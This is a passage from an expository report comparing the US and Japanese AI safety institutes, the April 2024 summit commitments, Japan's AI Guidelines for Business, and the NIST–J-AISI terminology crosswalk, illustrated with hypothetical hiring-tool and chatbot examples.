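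The first director was Akiko Murakami, who had researched natural language processing at IBM before moving into software development. She was also chief digital officer of Sompo Japan, an insurance company, and ran J-AISI part-time while keeping a senior post there. At the council's first meeting, on 29 February, she told the ministries that her work as a researcher, developer and business user of AI had given her different views of its risks. She wanted Japan to learn from the countries that were ahead and then to lead. At the same meeting, Takaichi Sanae, the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries and research bodies to help staff J-AISI, according to the minutes. The LDP had already complained in December that the officials on the government's AI teams all had other jobs.

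### How the two institutes compared

Neither institute had a law of its own. NIST launched the US AISI "at President Biden's direction", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In Japan, the council of ministries is based on an administrative outline, and the secretariat is part of an agency that already existed. This made both institutes quick to set up and easy to change. The US AISI outlasted the order that gave it most of its work, but the government later renamed it.

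Neither institute was a regulator, so both also had little power over companies. But the US AISI belonged to a department that could demand reports from the largest developers, and the order tied the content of those reports to NIST's guidance on red-teaming. J-AISI had no comparable backing, so if it published advice on how to test the virus chatbot, the developer could ignore it.

The institutes' funding is the hardest thing to compare. For the 2025 financial year, NIST asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million and 44 more posts for its AI work, which included the US AISI but also other research, standards and testing. By IPA's account, this would have increased the number of posts from 28 to 72. The request doesn't show how much money NIST already had for this work. Takaichi told the AI Strategy Council in December 2023 that the Japanese government had secured about 300 billion yen for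 AI in that year's supplementary budget, but that was for AI policy in general. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) has no budget figure for the institute.

J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in January 2025. In a November 2024 presentation, it estimated that the US AISI also had about 30 and aimed for about 80, while the British institute had 100 and the EU's AI Office about 60. The American figures look plausible because they are close to the 28 and 72 posts in NIST's budget request, which also suggests that the planned growth depended on Congress.

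The two institutes had similar headcounts, but the US AISI had much more outside help. Its head, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on the executive order at the White House, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The institute could also draw on the rest of NIST and on a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, which had more than 200 members by May 2024. A year after the order, the department put the number at about 280.

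The consortium's members worked in five groups, on generative AI, AI-made content, evaluation of capabilities, red-teaming, and safety and security. IPA's researchers found that the big technology companies each sent dozens of people to these groups and actively helped develop test methods. NIST signed confidentiality agreements with the members so that it could use their knowledge and tools. This gave a staff of about 30 access to far more expertise than it could have hired. The drawback is that it also gave the companies a say in the methods that others might later use to test them.

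J-AISI's nearest equivalent was its group of five affiliated bodies, with which it signed a partnership agreement in August 2024. They had capable researchers but did not build the models that most worried governments.

The gap between the institutes was widest in access to the models themselves. J-AISI's status report describes the American and British institutes as working with companies to evaluate models and develop tools for doing so. It lists no evaluation of an unreleased model by J-AISI. Such work was still an ambition nearly two years after J-AISI's launch. *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), published that December by Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, urged the government to turn J-AISI into a body that the world's developers would ask to evaluate frontier models before release. The party wanted J-AISI to rely on other organisations for this at first and build its own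 technical capacity later. It also called for cooperation agreements with the main developers and suggested the British institute as the benchmark.

### J-AISI's account of its weaknesses

In the status report it published in February 2025, J-AISI acknowledged that it could not find enough people. AI specialists were scarce everywhere, and restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions made it harder to compete for them. A good red-teamer could presumably earn far more at an AI company.

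The report's second criticism is that the Japanese governance structure is "multi-layered" and hard to run flexibly, because so many agencies take part. J-AISI is partly a virtual organisation, whose participants belong to bodies with different computer systems and rules on handling information. If an American official sent J-AISI a confidential note about a weakness in a model, the best person to assess it might work at RIKEN, whose rules on storing such a document might not match IPA's. Someone would have to settle that before anyone read the note. Such delays are a problem because, by J-AISI's own description, products in the field change every month or quarter.

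J-AISI also faced requests to work outside its main subject. Users of AI found it easier to deal with one body for both the use of AI and its safety, and they also wanted help with matters such as data quality and copyright. These requests were reasonable, but a staff of 30 could not meet them all and also become expert in testing frontier models.

J-AISI's complaints are believable, although an agency that wants more staff has some reason to exaggerate its difficulties. The structure it described matches the published organisation charts, and Takaichi had asked for help with staff two weeks after the launch. J-AISI planned to recruit more people on secondment from companies and to build a shared system for exchanging information. It also saw an advantage in being part of a government agency, because it could promote national policy on AI safety directly.

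### What the pair could do together

To test the virus chatbot together before its release, the two institutes would have needed the developer to give them both access. They would also have needed biologists and engineers to design the questions, run them and judge the answers, and rules between the two governments for sharing results that could help a terrorist. The US AISI could build all of this up, but not quickly with about 30 people. J-AISI had no research laboratory, no legal claim on the developer and no common rules on information even among its own members. It could borrow researchers from the affiliated bodies, which made some joint testing of models already on the market possible, but a joint test of an unreleased American model was much less realistic.

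Neither institute could issue rules for companies, so they could not create a shared one either. They could still exchange drafts, agree on definitions, translate each other's documents and compare their governments' existing guidance. This work needs a few people who know the texts well, but no secret information or developer's consent. NIST had already done such work in earlier crosswalks, and Biden had told the Commerce Department to work with allies on terminology and risk management.

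J-AISI's status report dates the start of the comparison between the AI RMF and Japan's business guidelines to January 2024, but the institute's November 2024 presentation gives February. If the earlier date is right, officials were working on the two institutes' main joint product before the Japanese institute existed.

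## What the two governments promised in Washington, April 2024

President Biden received Kishida at the White House for an official visit on 10 April 2024, eight weeks after J-AISI's launch. That day the two governments published a leaders' statement and a longer fact sheet on planned cooperation. Both contain promises about the AI safety institutes.

### One sentence and two paragraphs

The *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is eleven pages long and has one sentence on AI safety. That sentence is on page five, after the sections on defence and space and right after praise for $110 million in AI research funding for four universities. Biden and Kishida wrote that they were "committed to further advancing the Hiroshima AI Process" and to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes". "Strengthening" implies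 that the institutes were already collaborating, and the only collaboration between them that the governments named that day was the crosswalk.

The details are in two paragraphs of the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), whose text the two governments had coordinated. The paragraphs contain five promises:

1. widen support for the Hiroshima AI Process among other governments and "AI actors"
2. support each other in establishing the two institutes
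3. collaborate on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety
4. complete the crosswalk between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the AI RMF, which was already under way
5. cooperate on AI-generated content, including by labelling official material and doing technical research

Promise 1 repeated the G7 ministers' December 2023 agreement to seek support from governments outside the G7. It is also the easiest promise to check. A group of supporting countries, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, began in May 2024 and had 66 countries taking part by March 2026 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The two governments did not say in April how they would divide the work of recruiting these countries, so it is hard to tell how much credit the United States deserves.

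The English wording of promise 2 is odd because the governments "acknowledged and plan to support each other in establishing" institutes that both had already announced. The Japanese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *ファクトシート* (2024), is a provisional translation but is clearer. In it, the governments recognise the establishment of both institutes and intend to support each other. They did not say whether the support would be staff, training, money or advice, so it would be difficult to show that either government had broken this promise.

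Promise 3 is the most ambitious. For the virus chatbot, a shared standard would mean that the institutes agree on how much help with a dangerous virus is too much, and a shared method would mean that they agree on which questions the testers ask and who marks the answers. If their evaluations were interoperable, J-AISI could rely on an American test report without repeating the test. But the governments committed only to "future collaboration" on these things, and a few meetings would be enough to keep that promise.

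The translators used two different Japanese words for "standards". In promise 3 they wrote *kijun*, which can also mean criteria, while for AI-generated content they wrote *kikaku*, the usual word for technical specifications. Japanese officials may therefore have read promise 3 as mainly about criteria for judging whether a system is safe, which was J-AISI's first duty, and less about formal standards like those ISO publishes.

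Promise 4 is strictly a progress report, since the governments wrote that the crosswalk was "currently underway". Its stated purpose was to promote interoperability between their policy frameworks. They did not say when they would finish it, though abandoning it after announcing it at a summit would have been embarrassing. Japan's ministries did not publish the AI Guidelines for Business until 19 April, nine days after the summit, so the officials must have been comparing the AI RMF with a draft.

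Only Promise 5 committed the governments to change anything about the material they publish. They would authenticate and label official material and detect content that AI had made or altered, "to the extent possible and appropriate". They also planned to do research and work on standards "independently and cooperatively", so each could do most of it alone.

Both governments had reasons to cooperate against disinformation, according to *偽情報対策における日米協力の展望と課題*, a commentary on the summit by Kuwahara Kyoko (2024), a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs. The American government was watching for AI-made disinformation before the presidential election that November and probably hoped Japan would take similar measures. Japan had already seen a forged document that looked like a Foreign Ministry cable spread in 2023, during the dispute over treated water from the Fukushima nuclear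 plant.

Labelling probably would not have helped in the Fukushima case. A ministry can authenticate a document by attaching a digital signature, which the reader's software checks against the ministry's published key. A forger without the ministry's secret key cannot make a valid signature, so a fake press release would fail the check. But the Fukushima forgery purported to be an official cable, and readers do not expect a leaked cable to carry a public signature. Kuwahara also found the next steps unclear and thought Japan would struggle to cooperate at the level the United States wanted. Japanese ministries each worked on disinformation separately, and no central body was responsible for it.

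### What force the promises had

The governments introduced the fact sheet as an overview of "political understandings" and of plans for further cooperation. Political understandings are not legally binding, so neither government could take the other to a tribunal for ignoring one, and neither needed its legislature's approval to make one. A government that breaks one mainly risks embarrassment and losing some of its partner's trust. The Japanese translation is weaker still, because it uses *kenkai*, an ordinary word for views or opinions, for "understandings".

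The leaders' statement has no greater legal force. The official American record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2024), includes a note, which would be unusual on a treaty, that no original was available for checking the text.

The governments gave no deadline, budget or responsible official for the AI safety institutes, and they did not plan a joint test. They were more specific on other subjects in the same fact sheet, even though summit documents often lack legal force. They set deadlines of June 2024 for the first meeting of a working group on repairing ships in Japan and March 2026 for launching two Japanese satellites carrying American military equipment. The US National Science Foundation committed $25 million to research on the bioeconomy, and the governments named the offices held by the two co-chairs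 of a group on defence technology.

The governments also made a more ambitious interoperability promise for internet-connected devices such as cameras and door locks. They planned a working group to write an action plan for mutual recognition of their cybersecurity labels. Under mutual recognition, a lock that had earned the Japanese label would also count as labelled in the United States. A crosswalk cannot achieve this, because it does not require any official body to accept a company's evidence. Mutual recognition for AI would have required an official in Osaka to accept the bias test that our imaginary company ran on its hiring tool in America. But the two AI frameworks had no label or certificate to recognise, so promising this in April 2024 would have been premature.

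A simple cooperation agreement would have been less premature. In time for the visit, NIST signed one on quantum computing with AIST, a research body affiliated with J-AISI. RIKEN, another affiliated body, had a new memorandum with an American government laboratory on using AI for science. The organisations around the two institutes could evidently agree on such documents, but they did not produce one on AI safety.

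### The American agreement with Britain

On 1 April, nine days before the summit, the United States had made a more detailed agreement with Britain. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on a partnership between their institutes. It took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes the main points.

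| Subject | US–UK memorandum, as summarised | US–Japan fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed by two ministers | Overview without signatures |
| Evaluations | A shared approach, including methods, infrastructure and processes | "Future collaboration" on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations |
| Joint test | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | None |
| Staff | Explore exchanges between the institutes | Nothing on exchanges between the institutes |
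| Information | Share it across all the institutes' activities, within laws and contracts | Nothing specific to the institutes |
| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | Technical research on AI-generated content |
| International standards | Work with other governments on standards for safety testing | Standards development for AI-generated content |
| Existing guidance | No comparison mentioned | Crosswalk under way |
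| Official material | Not mentioned | Authenticate and label it |
| Deadline | None | None |

The memorandum was probably no more binding than the fact sheet. According to the British summary, the institutes "intend to" do each of these things, and they intend only to "explore" staff exchanges. The British got a more detailed list, including one item that outsiders could easily check.

That item was the joint test. If both institutes put the same 100 questions about viruses to the same chatbot, the Americans might judge that 10 of the answers would help an attacker, and the British that 25 would. The two teams could then review the answers they disagreed on and find out whether they ran the model differently or one team marked the answers more strictly. They might never notice the problem if they only discussed methods. They also would not need special access from the developer, since the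 model would be publicly accessible.

Donelan told the UK Parliament that the memorandum would let the institutes follow through on commitments from the Bletchley Park summit. Japan had also backed the summit's statement on testing, in which governments planned to exchange staff and develop shared methods. The April fact sheet was therefore less specific about staff exchanges than the statement both governments had supported five months earlier.

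In the memorandum, the American and British governments also committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries. Japan was an obvious candidate because it was one of the few other countries with an institute. Raimondo, whose department housed the US AISI, was present on 10 April, according to a list of participants preserved by the American Presidency Project (2024).

### Why Japan got a looser text

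Neither government appears to have explained the difference. One likely reason is that J-AISI was new. The British institute had grown out of an existing taskforce and had been able to work on a partnership with the Americans since November. J-AISI was still looking for staff at the end of February, and the governments' reference to "establishing" the institutes suggests they regarded the work as unfinished. But a new institute can still promise to run a test later, and the British summary contains no deadline that J-AISI would have risked missing.

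A shortage of testers is a better explanation for the lack of a joint test. J-AISI did no research of its own, and months after the summit it was still much smaller than the British institute. This evidence is indirect, but J-AISI probably had no more people when it was eight weeks old than it did later. The US AISI was also small, though it could borrow staff from the rest of NIST.

American worries about Japan's ability to keep secrets may also have mattered. In the White House's *Background Press Call Previewing the Official Visit of Prime Minister Kishida Fumio* (2024), held the evening before the summit, a reporter asked how far Japan was from the level of information security that would satisfy the United States and its closest intelligence partners, a group that includes Britain. An official replied that Japan had taken substantial steps but had more work to do, possibly including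 new laws. Kuwahara also cited a CSIS report from that month that described the intelligence relationship between the two countries as weak. A government would hesitate to share questions that reveal how to obtain a virus. However, the official was talking about sensitive information in general, and no public source connects this concern to the AI text.

Another possible reason is that the visit was mainly about defence. On the same White House call, officials said they had prepared more than 70 results, compared with the usual dozen or perhaps 20, and stressed the security ones. They mentioned AI only in connection with joint university research and never mentioned the institutes. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-United States of America Relations* (2024) summarises the 85-minute meeting and mentions AI in a sentence about staying competitive in advanced technologies. In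 his opening statement to the press afterwards, Kishida listed AI with decarbonisation and startups as areas for cooperation, according to the Cabinet Public Affairs Office's *Joint Press Conference by the Leaders of Japan and the United States* (2024).

This explains why the leaders themselves said so little about AI safety. It is a less convincing explanation for the vague fact sheet, which included details as small as a Japanese seismometer on a spacecraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan.

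Reports from before the visit suggest that AI safety was a minor part of the AI text too. On 31 March Jiji Press (2024), in *AI・半導体で連携強化*, reported that the governments were preparing a joint statement and a separate document with the details. The report presented AI, alongside semiconductors, as a matter of economic and technological cooperation. The Asahi Shimbun expected a framework for AI research with Nvidia, Arm, Amazon and others, according to Takenaka (2024), in *US, Japan to call for deeper cooperation in AI, semiconductors, Asahi says*. Neither report mentioned the institutes. Officials may have added the safety paragraph late, or they may have thought that journalists would prefer to hear about investment. Journalists did emphasise investment afterwards, in the Bloomberg News story *Biden and Kishida Enlist Amazon, Nvidia to Fund AI Research* (2024) and in Jiji Press's coverage,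 which picked out the university money.

The best-supported of these explanations are that J-AISI was new and that it lacked testers. Both also fit what the governments did announce. The crosswalk needed few people and was already under way, so the governments could announce it with little risk of failing to deliver.

### Later agreements

The two institutes do not appear to have published a signed agreement with each other by July 2026. The closest equivalent is a memorandum between the two governments, signed on 28 October 2025 as part of their Technology Prosperity Deal. Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, signed it, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The Japanese party is the Cabinet Office, not J-AISI, according to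 the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, noted that the deal is not legally binding.

By then the Trump administration had renamed the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the memorandum, the governments list "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and J-AISI among their aims, so they treated it as an existing partnership whose direction they wanted to change. The White House described this change alongside coordinated AI exports and stronger protection of technology. Interoperability remained an aim. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's text, the governments promise to promote mutual understanding of the two countries' AI guidelines and to harmonise practices where applicable. This is close to the purpose of the 2024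 crosswalk, but the surrounding aims are now largely commercial.

J-AISI can sign agreements in its own name. On 29 October 2025, the day after the governments' deal, it signed one with Anthropic on exchanging information about how companies evaluate their models (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). In May 2026 it signed one with OpenAI on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). The US AISI had signed research and testing agreements with the same two companies in August 2024, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

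Institutes in other countries have also signed agreements directly with each other. Canada's and South Korea's did so in 2026, according to *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026). The crosswalk shows that the American and Japanese institutes cooperated without such an agreement. But without an agreement, their staff would have to settle who may read a confidential test result, and how to store it, each time they wanted to share one.

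## Japan's business guidelines and the comparison of terms, April 2024

On 19 April 2024, nine days after the Washington summit, Japan's industry and communications ministries published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business. At the end of the month, J-AISI and NIST published the first part of their crosswalk, a six-page table that compares terms in the guidelines with those in the AI RMF. Some of the paired terms mean nearly the same thing, but others only appear to, and a company that treated those as equivalent could leave out work that one of the texts describes.

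### Who the guidelines are for

MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024) covers every organisation that develops, provides or uses AI in its work, including government bodies. The ministries divide these organisations into three groups. AI developers build models and systems, AI providers turn them into products or services, and AI business users use those products or services in their work. One organisation can belong to all three groups. The guidelines do not cover private individuals or companies that only supply data, so whoever trains a model on bought data is responsible for that data.

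Iino's slides give the example of a hiring tool. A company's AI department is the developer, its systems and personnel-development departments are the provider, and the recruiters in its offices around the world are the business users. The guidelines are not addressed to job applicants, although many of the provisions exist to protect people like them.

The main text covers the kind of society the ministries want and ten "common guiding principles" for reaching it:

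1. human-centric: respect human rights, and do not build AI to manipulate people
2. safety: avoid damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment
3. fairness: try to remove harmful bias, and judge whether any unavoidable bias is acceptable
4. privacy protection: obey data-protection law and respect people's legitimate expectations
5. security: protect systems against tampering
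6. transparency: keep records, and give people suitable information
7. accountability: take responsibility, and explain how the organisation follows the principles
8. education and literacy: train staff, and help others to understand AI
9. fair competition: help to keep the market for AI open to new businesses
10. innovation: contribute to innovation in society as a whole

Companies carry out the first seven principles themselves and pursue the last three with governments and communities. The ministries use softer wording for those three, and they cover fair competition in a single sentence with no details.

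A table then adds duties for each group. On fairness, the developer of the hiring tool checks the old application forms and the algorithm for bias. The provider checks the tool's settings and any outside information the tool uses, and the recruiters watch for bias in what they enter. The common text still applies to a group that has no extra duties under a principle.

The practical advice is in the appendices. Appendices 3, 4 and 5, for developers, providers and business users respectively, repeat each provision from the main text and add explanations, methods and references. For example, a developer can look for personal data in its training material with named-entity recognition, software that identifies items such as names and places. Appendix 7 has checklists and a worksheet for planning a company's own measures and setting a date to review them. Appendix 8 follows an imaginary AI product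 through all three groups. In August 2024, its only case was a hiring tool.

The ministries had read the AI RMF before they wrote the guidelines. It is third on the list of foreign sources that MIC (2024) issued with them, and Iino names it among ten texts from which officials drew the common principles. In a footnote on transparency, the ministries compare their use of the word with NIST's. Some of the agreement later recorded in the crosswalk therefore came from Japanese officials borrowing from the American text.

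### The part on advanced AI

Part 2.D of the guidelines, for businesses involved with the most advanced AI systems, carries over the Hiroshima principles. The ministries write that they based it on the G7's December 2023 framework. Its twelve items cover the same subjects as the eleven principles for developers and the twelfth that the G7 ministers added for all AI actors. Providers and business users should follow the first eleven as far as they fit their role, and everyone should follow the twelfth. Developers of advanced systems should also comply with the G7 code of conduct, which is in Appendix 3.

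Part 2.D is less detailed than the code. The developer of the virus chatbot would find red-teaming under item I, but would have to turn to the code for the G7's list of dangers to test for, such as biological weapons.

The English translation, which the ministries call provisional, also has the wrong details under items VIII to XI. The text under each belongs to the next item. Item IX is about using AI for problems such as climate change and health, but the text under it is about technical standards, the subject of item X. The text under item X is about the quality of training data. The headings are in the right order, so a careful reader can work out which text belongs where.

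Since NIST and J-AISI compared the guidelines with the AI RMF, Part 2.D could in principle connect the American framework to the G7 text. The connection is weak in the first crosswalk because the two institutes cite only the ten common principles, not Part 2.D. A reader can still link the two texts indirectly, because the ministries tie item I, on testing, to the safety and transparency principles, and the crosswalk pairs safety with three of NIST's characteristics. But this indirect link leaves out red-teaming, the most useful part of item I.

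### Later versions

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have updated them three times. Version 1.01 came out on 22 November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), and version 1.1 in March 2025. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, was still the latest when the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) described it in July 2026. J-AISI helps run the updates as a joint secretariat.

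Japan passed an act in 2025 to promote AI research and use. The preface to MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) cites the act, but the guidelines are still not binding. The ministries renamed Part 2.D after the Hiroshima principles, so the table of contents now shows its origin. They also widened the description of developers to include post-training, in which a developer adjusts a model after its initial training, for instance to make it behave as people intend.

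Part of the reason for the update was that expert advisers had told MIC and METI that words such as "learning" had several meanings and could mislead readers. The advisers also wanted more on AI agents and on AI that controls physical machines, but worried that small firms and local governments would struggle with an ever longer text.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's list of such tables, includes an August 2025 revision of a comparison with an international standard, but no revision of the crosswalk with Japan's guidelines. A company that uses the table in December 2026 is therefore working from Japanese text three updates old. The ten principles have not changed much in outline, so the table is still useful as an introduction, but the company should check any definition that matters to it against version 1.2 of the guidelines.

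### The Singapore precedent

NIST had already made a crosswalk with one foreign government. In October 2023, it worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to match the AI RMF to AI Verify, the authority's framework for testing AI systems. This was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The work was part of a wider economic partnership between the two countries, so it did not need a safety institute in either.

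The Singapore table, which NIST (2023) dated 12 October, contains no definitions. One row lists Govern 1, the AI RMF category on having risk policies in place, beside the numbers of AI Verify items on transparency, safety, security, fairness and other subjects. A company that had completed fairness items 7.2, 7.7 and 7.8 could see that this work was relevant to Govern 1. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the purpose is to show users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other.

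Singapore's ministry went further and wrote that the mapping had achieved interoperability. This overstates the result, because a list of item numbers shows where two frameworks cover the same subject, but not whether the work done to meet one is enough to meet the other.

J-AISI and NIST began by comparing the meanings of terms. Neither seems to have explained the choice, but it was sensible because the Japanese guidelines are not a testing framework, so they had no test items to match, and they were still a draft when the work started.

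### How the Japanese crosswalk began

J-AISI's status report dates the start to January 2024, but the institute's October 2024 slides, *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定*, date the comparison of terms to February through April. Both could be right if ministry officials made the first contacts in January and J-AISI took over after its launch on 14 February, but no public document describes such a handover.

The government consulted the public on the draft guidelines from 19 January to 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The ministries seem to have left parts of the draft unchanged, which made working from it less risky. The English translation of version 1.0, dated 19 April, still describes J-AISI's February launch as a plan in a footnote.

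The summit raised the project's standing within J-AISI. On 25 April J-AISI presented its research plans for the year on a single slide, which opened with Kishida's visit to Washington. The slide listed safety evaluation, red-teaming and the crosswalk with the United States as the three priorities. It scheduled the first results for April, and J-AISI published the table on 30 April. NIST gives the date as 29 April, probably because of the time difference.

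NIST lists J-AISI as the provider of the table, but lists itself as the provider of the Singapore one. It also warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other framework, or that either text fully covers the other. An American company therefore cannot use the table as evidence that NIST accepts work done under the Japanese guidelines.

J-AISI hoped that the table would be useful beyond the two countries. Its slides from June 2024 show a diagram with the AI RMF at the centre, connected to Singapore's AI Verify, ISO standards, OECD and EU texts and the Japanese guidelines. The first crosswalk does not quite let a Japanese company go from a Japanese term to its American equivalent and then to Singapore's, because its rows are NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, while the rows of the Singapore table are NIST's functions, so the two tables have no rows in common. Even with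 matching rows, as in translating a translation, each step would add its own errors.

### Where the vocabularies match

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* has one column for the AI RMF's seven characteristics and another for the Japanese principles. It lists 13 terms under the seven characteristics, counting fairness and the management of harmful bias as one. Seven of the terms have definitions in both columns, five have no Japanese definition, and one has no American definition.

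| Term | AI RMF | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances | The same, and avoids badly wrong decisions about unrelated events |
| Security | Maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use | The same three aims, through measures that are reasonable for current technology |
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Works satisfactorily for the requirements, including accuracy |
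| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | Works satisfactorily for the requirements |
| Safety | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Companies should not harm stakeholders' lives, bodies and property |
| Transparency | People who interact with the system can get information about it | Companies give stakeholders appropriate information and keep the system verifiable |
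| Fairness | Addresses harmful bias and discrimination; three categories of bias | Companies try to end discrimination and judge whether unavoidable bias is acceptable |
| Validation | Objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of its intended use | No definition |
| Resilience | Withstands unexpected events, or degrades safely | No clear mention |
| Explainability | How the system works | No definition |
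| Interpretability | What the output means, given the system's purpose | No definition |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | No definition |
| Accountability | No definition | Companies answer to stakeholders for traceability and for following the principles |

Robustness and security are the terms that match most closely. In both texts, robustness includes the hiring tool working as well on applications from Osaka as on those from Chicago. The Japanese text adds that unrelated events should not make the tool go badly wrong. For example, if a recruiter uploads an invoice by mistake, the tool should not recommend it for interview. Security in both texts includes protecting the tool against theft, tampering and breakdown. The Japanese text adds that nobody can remove every weakness.

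The Japanese and US definitions of accuracy differ more than they appear to. Suppose the company required the tool to agree with a panel of experienced recruiters on 75 of every 100 applications, and it agrees on 80. By the definition in the Japanese column, the tool is accurate because it meets the requirement. NIST uses the word for how close the results are to the truth, so an American customer would want to know the agreement rate of 80 percent. The ministries' guidelines mention accuracy as part of reliability but do not define it separately, so the two institutes seem to have based this entry on the definition of reliability.

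The fairness entries agree on the main point, since both leave the company to decide whether recommending 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 similarly qualified women is acceptable. But under this entry the institutes cite only one of the guidelines' two sections on fairness. They leave out the one a recruiter would probably find more useful, which advises companies to consider bringing in human judgement.

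### What the gaps mean

An empty cell in the table means that one side does not define the term, though its text may still cover the subject. The Japanese ministries give no general definition of privacy, for example, but it is one of their ten principles, and under it companies publish a privacy policy and obey the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

The gap on validation is more serious. To validate the hiring tool in NIST's sense, a company needs objective evidence that the tool does its intended job, perhaps from checking whether the people it recommends do well once hired. The nearest Japanese idea in the table is verifiability, which mainly involves keeping logs so that someone can examine the tool's decisions later. A company could keep good logs even if the tool picked poor employees. Iino's outline of the AI life cycle does have developers test a model's usefulness in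 trials, but the table does not show this.

Explainability and interpretability are also hard to match. When a hiring tool rejects an applicant, explainability in NIST's terms concerns how the tool reached its score, and interpretability concerns what the score means for the job. The Japanese guidelines have a section on improving both, but its stated purpose is partly to reassure people, which can conflict with explaining the tool accurately. For example, a company could tell applicants a simple story about how the tool weighs experience. They might find it reassuring, but it would not meet NIST's definition of explainability if the tool's real calculations were quite different.

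The institutes note that the Japanese guidelines concentrate on security rather than resilience. The guidelines partly cover resilience by having companies plan how to respond when a system becomes unsafe, but they give less guidance on keeping a damaged system partly working.

The table ends with four Japanese terms that the AI RMF does not define: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Human-centric is the most important because the ministries treat respect for human rights as the basis for everything else. An American company that worked only through NIST's seven characteristics could miss the Japanese guidelines' warning against using AI to manipulate people's decisions and emotions. Literacy is a smaller gap than it appears, since Govern 2 of the AI RMF already covers training for the responsible staff. A company probably has little to compare under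 fair competition and innovation, because they are aims of Japanese industrial policy and it is difficult to say how a firm with a hiring tool could fall short of them.

### Reading "safe" as "safety"

The safety principle in Japan's guidelines covers both the environment and people's minds. J-AISI and NIST left these out of the definition in the table, although the title of the section they cite beneath it includes them. They may have worked from an earlier draft or shortened the sentence. The omission of the environment makes the Japanese definition look narrower than the American one. NIST's definition also includes health, which could cover mental health, but it does not mention minds separately.

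Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a companion for lonely people. Its American staff check that the chatbot does not encourage self-harm or give dangerous medical advice, and they record it as safe for adults in ordinary use. The Osaka office copies this finding into the safety section of its Japanese report. Under the Japanese guidelines, the company should also ask whether the chatbot could cause its users mental harm, for instance if an update suddenly changed its personality. Under the human-centric principle, it should consider whether users rely on the chatbot too much. The office skips both questions because the two definitions look alike.

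A Japanese report can mislead American readers too. The Japanese safety principle includes accuracy, reliability and robustness, so the institutes cite it beside both "safe" and "valid and reliable" in NIST's terms. A Japanese hospital might use the safety section of a report to show that its cancer-detection tool reads 95 of every 100 scans correctly. NIST would treat this as evidence of accuracy, but an American manager might take it as evidence of safety and not ask whether the misread scans included the most dangerous tumours.

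The definitions also differ in that NIST describes a property of a system and the ministries describe a duty of a company. If a hospital used the tool on children when the developer had tested it only on adults, it could harm patients even though the system was safe under its defined conditions. The Japanese safety principle directly covers this mistake because it includes keeping to the intended use.

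### Reading "accountable" as "accountability"

NIST combines "accountable and transparent" into one characteristic, but its column of the table defines only transparency. The Japanese ministries treat the two as separate principles and explain in a note that people sometimes define accountability as explainability. The usual Japanese translation of accountability, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means a responsibility to explain, which may be why the ministries name the principle with a transliteration of the English word. They put information disclosure under transparency and use "accountability" only for taking actual and legal responsibility.

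Suppose the company with the hiring tool publishes a web page describing what the tool does, which data it uses and how well it performs. Its American staff could reasonably count the page towards "accountable and transparent". If the Osaka office then ticked off accountability on the Japanese checklist, it would be wrong, because the page belongs under transparency. For accountability, the company would also:

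- appoint a responsible person
- settle by contract or other agreement who answers for what
- make it possible to trace where data and decisions came from
- keep the documents and explain how it follows the principles

Iino's slides add that recruiters who use AI output to assess people should apply human judgement and, within reason, offer a contact point for questions.

Govern 2 of the AI RMF is about accountability structures, under which the right people have the authority, responsibility and training to manage AI risks. It does not appear in the first crosswalk, which covers only the seven characteristics. A Japanese company that sees no American definition of responsibility there could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the AI RMF has nothing on the subject.

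Lawyers may give the Japanese definition more legal weight than it has. The guidelines are voluntary, so a company does not become legally liable for its hiring tool just by following them. However, a court could enforce a contract that divides responsibility between the developer and the employer.

### J-AISI's own caveat

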